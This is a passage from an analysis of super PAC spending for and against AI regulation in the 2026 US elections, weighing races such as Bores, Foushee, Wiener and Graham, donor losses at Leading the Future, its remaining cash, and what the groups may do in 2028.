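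The ranking method for state races described earlier would have given Bores' primary a low score, because Lasher had co-sponsored the same AI law and the two candidates differed little on policy. Hashim and Irwin reported that Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future therefore spent $8.2 million to replace Bores with another supporter of regulation.

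There is still a reasonable case for defending Bores. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told WIRED that Leading the Future meant to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI regulation. If Public First had abandoned Bores, a legislator considering a similar bill would have had good reason to worry. But showing legislators that they would be defended doesn't require an unlimited budget, and they also noticed that Bores lost.

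Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but events after his defeat partly support him. The spending angered people whose money Leading the Future needed.

#### Foushee in North Carolina

Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly beat Nida Allam, a progressive challenger, in a Democratic primary in March. Public First spent $1.62 million supporting Foushee, about a ninth of what it spent on Bores.

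Of the four races, this one best supports the view that the spending affects results. Advertising tends to persuade more in primaries, and a small effect can decide a close contest. But Foushee was the incumbent and might have won anyway.

Foushee co-chairs the House Democratic Commission on AI, which matters more now that Democrats will control the House. After the election she promised to regulate chatbots and seek federal transparency rules and technical standards. How much Public First gained depends on what Allam would have done in the seat. Helping to defeat Allam, a progressive, may also have lost the group some goodwill among Democrats who want the strictest AI laws.

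#### Wiener in California

Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in San Francisco. Hashim and Irwin reported that Public First gave another $3 million in October to a separate super PAC supporting him.

The network's $26.4 million in independent expenditures does not include that gift because the other committee was to spend the money. Adding it would lower the share that Public First spent on known losers from 67% to 60%. A fair account of a super PAC network has to include its grants as well as its advertisements, without counting the same dollar twice.

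San Francisco reliably elects Democrats, so the national swing cannot explain Wiener's win. But he was already a prominent state senator and might have won without the $3 million. The better argument for supporting him is that he is likely to stay interested in AI regulation in office, since he was writing AI laws before Public First existed.

#### Graham in South Carolina

Leading the Future spent more to support Republican senator Darline Graham than any other candidate in a competitive general election. Citation Needed later put the total at $5.2 million, while NDTV Profit put it at $4.1 million. Miller and colleagues counted $4.8 million in the final weeks alone. Graham received 46.5% of the vote and lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

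About half of the money came from Building the Future, a super PAC that the network set up to support candidates who favour data centres. It spent $2.51 million, all on Graham, according to Transformer's *Building the Future*. It reported no donations in the last quarter covered by its filings, which ended before its advertisements began in mid-October.

Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline", and Carson treated the result as proof that supporting data centres cannot help a candidate. Supporting them may well have hurt Graham, but Democrats also won Senate seats that night in Texas, Iowa and Kansas. Comparing Graham's vote with that of other Republicans on the South Carolina ballot would better indicate how much the issue hurt her.

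Money did little for Graham, as research would predict, since it came late in a general election and voters knew each candidate's party. Public First should expect the same if it tries to rescue a struggling ally in October 2028.

### Countering, discrediting and defeating the industry's campaigns

According to *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США*, the memo asks supporters of regulation to prepare to counter, discredit and eventually defeat the industry's campaigns, but the article does not say how. The midterms suggest what each aim could involve.

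Countering a campaign means spending on behalf of a candidate it attacks, or against one it supports. The weakness of this approach is that the rival chooses which races to contest. Leading the Future picked Bores' primary and drew almost two dollars in opposing spending for each dollar it spent. It could do so again by attacking a sympathetic candidate in an expensive media market. Public First could protect itself by capping in advance the share of its budget it spends on any single race, and by checking who would win the seat if its candidate lost.

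Discrediting the industry's campaigns means making their support embarrassing to receive. Advertisements can show voters who is paying for the other side's message, especially when that message is about immigration and the money comes from AI investors. Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation super PAC launched in June to oppose the industry's groups, came closest to doing only this. It spent $612,000 against Buckhout in North Carolina and more than $1 million each against Flint and the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez. All three lost. Buckhout and Flint were Republicans in a year that favored Democrats, so Guardrails Alliance's record, like those of the other groups, needs to be adjusted for that advantage.

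Public First is less well placed to make this attack because its largest known donor is an AI company, though it would be more credible if it published its own donors first. It is fair to tell voters that OpenAI's president funded an advertisement, but implying that a candidate took orders from him would need evidence.

Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog's complaint alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's findings. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept. Public First would be wise to describe this as an allegation rather than an established violation.

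Defeating the campaigns could mean beating their candidates, but the events of 2026 suggest that losing donors does a super PAC more harm.

### Leading the Future's donors

Leading the Future's main committee had raised roughly $76 million by mid-October 2026. Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and a married couple, Greg and Anna Brockman, gave $75 million of that between August 2025 and February 2026.

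The network has so few donors that losing one is serious. Brockman had planned to give another $25 million but backed out following the Bores race, after OpenAI employees objected. That amount was more than twice what the network spent on the general election. Hashim and Irwin attribute the backlash partly to reporting by their own publication, Transformer, so they are not neutral judges of what caused it.

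Ron Conway, a technology investor, gave Leading the Future only $500,000, but he was its sole named Democratic funder. In mid-October a spokesman said Conway regretted the donation and would not give again. Conway then started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats. Losing him mainly hurt the group's image, because it now has more trouble presenting itself to Democrats as bipartisan.

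That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. But the remaining donors can still pay. Miller and colleagues put Andreessen and Horowitz's political contributions this election cycle at $116 million, mainly to Republicans. That is more than twice what they gave Leading the Future. If they abandoned the super PAC, they could support candidates through party committees or a new group.

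### How much Leading the Future has left

Reports of the network's remaining cash differ mostly because they cover different committees on different dates.

| Date in 2026 | Amount | Whose money | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | More than $70 million claimed | Super PACs and affiliated nonprofits | The network's own count |
| Start of the year | $49.6 million | Super PACs only | Federal filings |
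| 31 March | $51.1 million | Main committee | Federal filing |
| 14 October | $23.8 million | Main committee | Federal filing |
| Latest filings before 29 October | $34 million | Whole network | The Intercept |
| After 3 November | Just over $20 million | Unclear | Stan |
| 10 November | $30 million | Unclear | ixbt.com |

The network's claim for the start of the year comes from NOTUS, and Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) took the lower figure from filings. The gap of about $20 million may be money in nonprofits, which the super PACs' filings do not cover. Public First Action's claim of $80 million is hard to check for the same reason. The March balance comes from Transformer's *Leading the Future*.

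By mid-October the main committee had given $47 million to other committees, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*, and held $23.8 million. Bot Mutiny reports that the whole network held $34 million, which implies about $10 million in its other committees. Between 16 October and late November, the network's reported spending rose by about $9 million, from $28.4 million to $37.3 million. Up to $2.5 million of the increase came from Building the Future, whose balance is unknown.

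Subtracting the late spending from $34 million leaves roughly $25 million to $28 million for the network. This is only an estimate because the trackers count a little differently, but it fits the other reports fairly well. "Just over $20 million" is plausible for the main committee alone, and $30 million is slightly high for the network. The super PACs' reports covering the period to 23 November should provide a firmer figure.

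### What to expect in 2028

Leading the Future wants to be a lasting force in federal and state politics, according to Libnanews's description of its website. After the group's July filing, its spokesman spoke of "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". Both statements imply that it plans to spend in 2028, but neither commits it to an amount or a race.

Hashim and Irwin suspect that Leading the Future will regroup with a much more partisan plan. Conway's departure and the Republican leanings of its other large donors support that guess. Public First would find a mainly Republican Leading the Future easier to oppose in Democratic primaries but harder to beat in Republican ones. The group would also have less influence over the Democrats who will run both chambers of Congress in 2027.

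Even if Leading the Future is weak, it would not be the only industry-backed opponent. Meta has backed a separate super PAC that planned to spend roughly $65 million, mostly on state races, according to Fox News. That is more than Leading the Future's reported spending on all congressional races, and the state offices it mostly targets make up half of the memo's list. A group that watches only Leading the Future could miss its most dangerous opponent in a state legislative race.

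The conservative group Alliance for a Better Future also spent about $2 million in the midterms on Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, all of whom lost, according to White. In Kansas, the group used an advertisement to promote AI and warn that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit". A message like that could do better in a Republican primary than it did in the 2026 general election.

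### When the winner disagrees with the donor

In February 2026 Leading the Future committed $5 million to Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman running for governor of Florida, Axios reported. The network spent more than $2 million on advertisements for him. He won, and then came out in favour of state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose.

Public First Action had also promoted Donalds, featuring him alongside three senators in its $15 million project in July for Republicans who backed guardrails, according to the Washington Examiner. Both networks can therefore claim to have helped the governor-elect, but only Public First can call his policy a success. It is unknown whether its advertisements influenced his position. Florida's voters and its current governor, Ron DeSantis, were already pushing Republicans there towards regulation.

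Leading the Future had similar trouble with other candidates it backed. It spent $1.1 million supporting Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, who after the election called for "federal guardrails" and said AI could "destroy our kids". It also spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Others have been more reliable. It spent nearly $600,000 supporting Jimmy Panetta of California, who after the election spoke of preserving American innovation and competitiveness in federal law.

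A super PAC cannot enforce a candidate's promise, and demanding a vote in return for spending could be bribery, but it can check a candidate's record before it spends. Leading the Future said in April that it chose candidates for their commitment to a national framework, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But NDTV Profit noted that many of the candidates it backed had little record on AI. A candidate with no record can move towards whatever voters want, and voters currently want more regulation.

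This may make Public First's winners look more reliable than they are. They too could change position if public concern faded or if a company planned a large data centre in their district. The group can reduce this risk by favouring candidates who have already written or voted for a bill, as Wiener and the Colorado legislator Manny Rutinel had. It should also publish how its winners vote, including the votes it disagrees with.

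### Leading the Future's case for a broad coalition

Leading the Future has presented its results, especially in the primaries, as a success. In the spring it claimed victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. The group had spent more than $1 million on Melissa Bean, who beat several candidates to her left in Illinois, and $1.4 million on four Texas Republicans who all won or reached runoffs. Its strategist Zac Moffatt said these results allowed it to support more "pro-innovation candidates".

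Some of that credit is plausibly deserved, since Bean faced real competition in a kind of election where money can help. The claim about North Carolina now looks weaker. Leading the Future helped Buckhout win a crowded Republican primary, but she lost in November.

After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, argued that anyone serious about regulation, including any "failed candidate" (presumably Bores), should seek "a broad coalition for action" because a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate. Hunt is right about the votes, and Public First Action supports Republicans for the same reason. Leading the Future even shares some allies with that effort. It backed Representative Jay Obernolte in his June primary, and he later sponsored the FRONTIER Act with a Democrat.

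The argument also suits Leading the Future, which benefits when nothing passes. With 44 Republicans in the new Senate, its side can lose three of them and still block a bill. A coalition broad enough to satisfy Leading the Future's funders might agree only on a weak federal law that overrides stronger state ones. Public First would do better to test Hunt's call by asking which duties for frontier developers Leading the Future would support and whether it would spend money to defend a Republican who voted for them.

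Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who now works at the progressive group Groundwork Collective, expects members of Congress to fear voters' views on AI more than pro-industry spending. That seems right for a member who has just watched Graham lose, but less certain for a Republican senator from a safe state, whose main risk is a primary, where a few million dollars can still matter.
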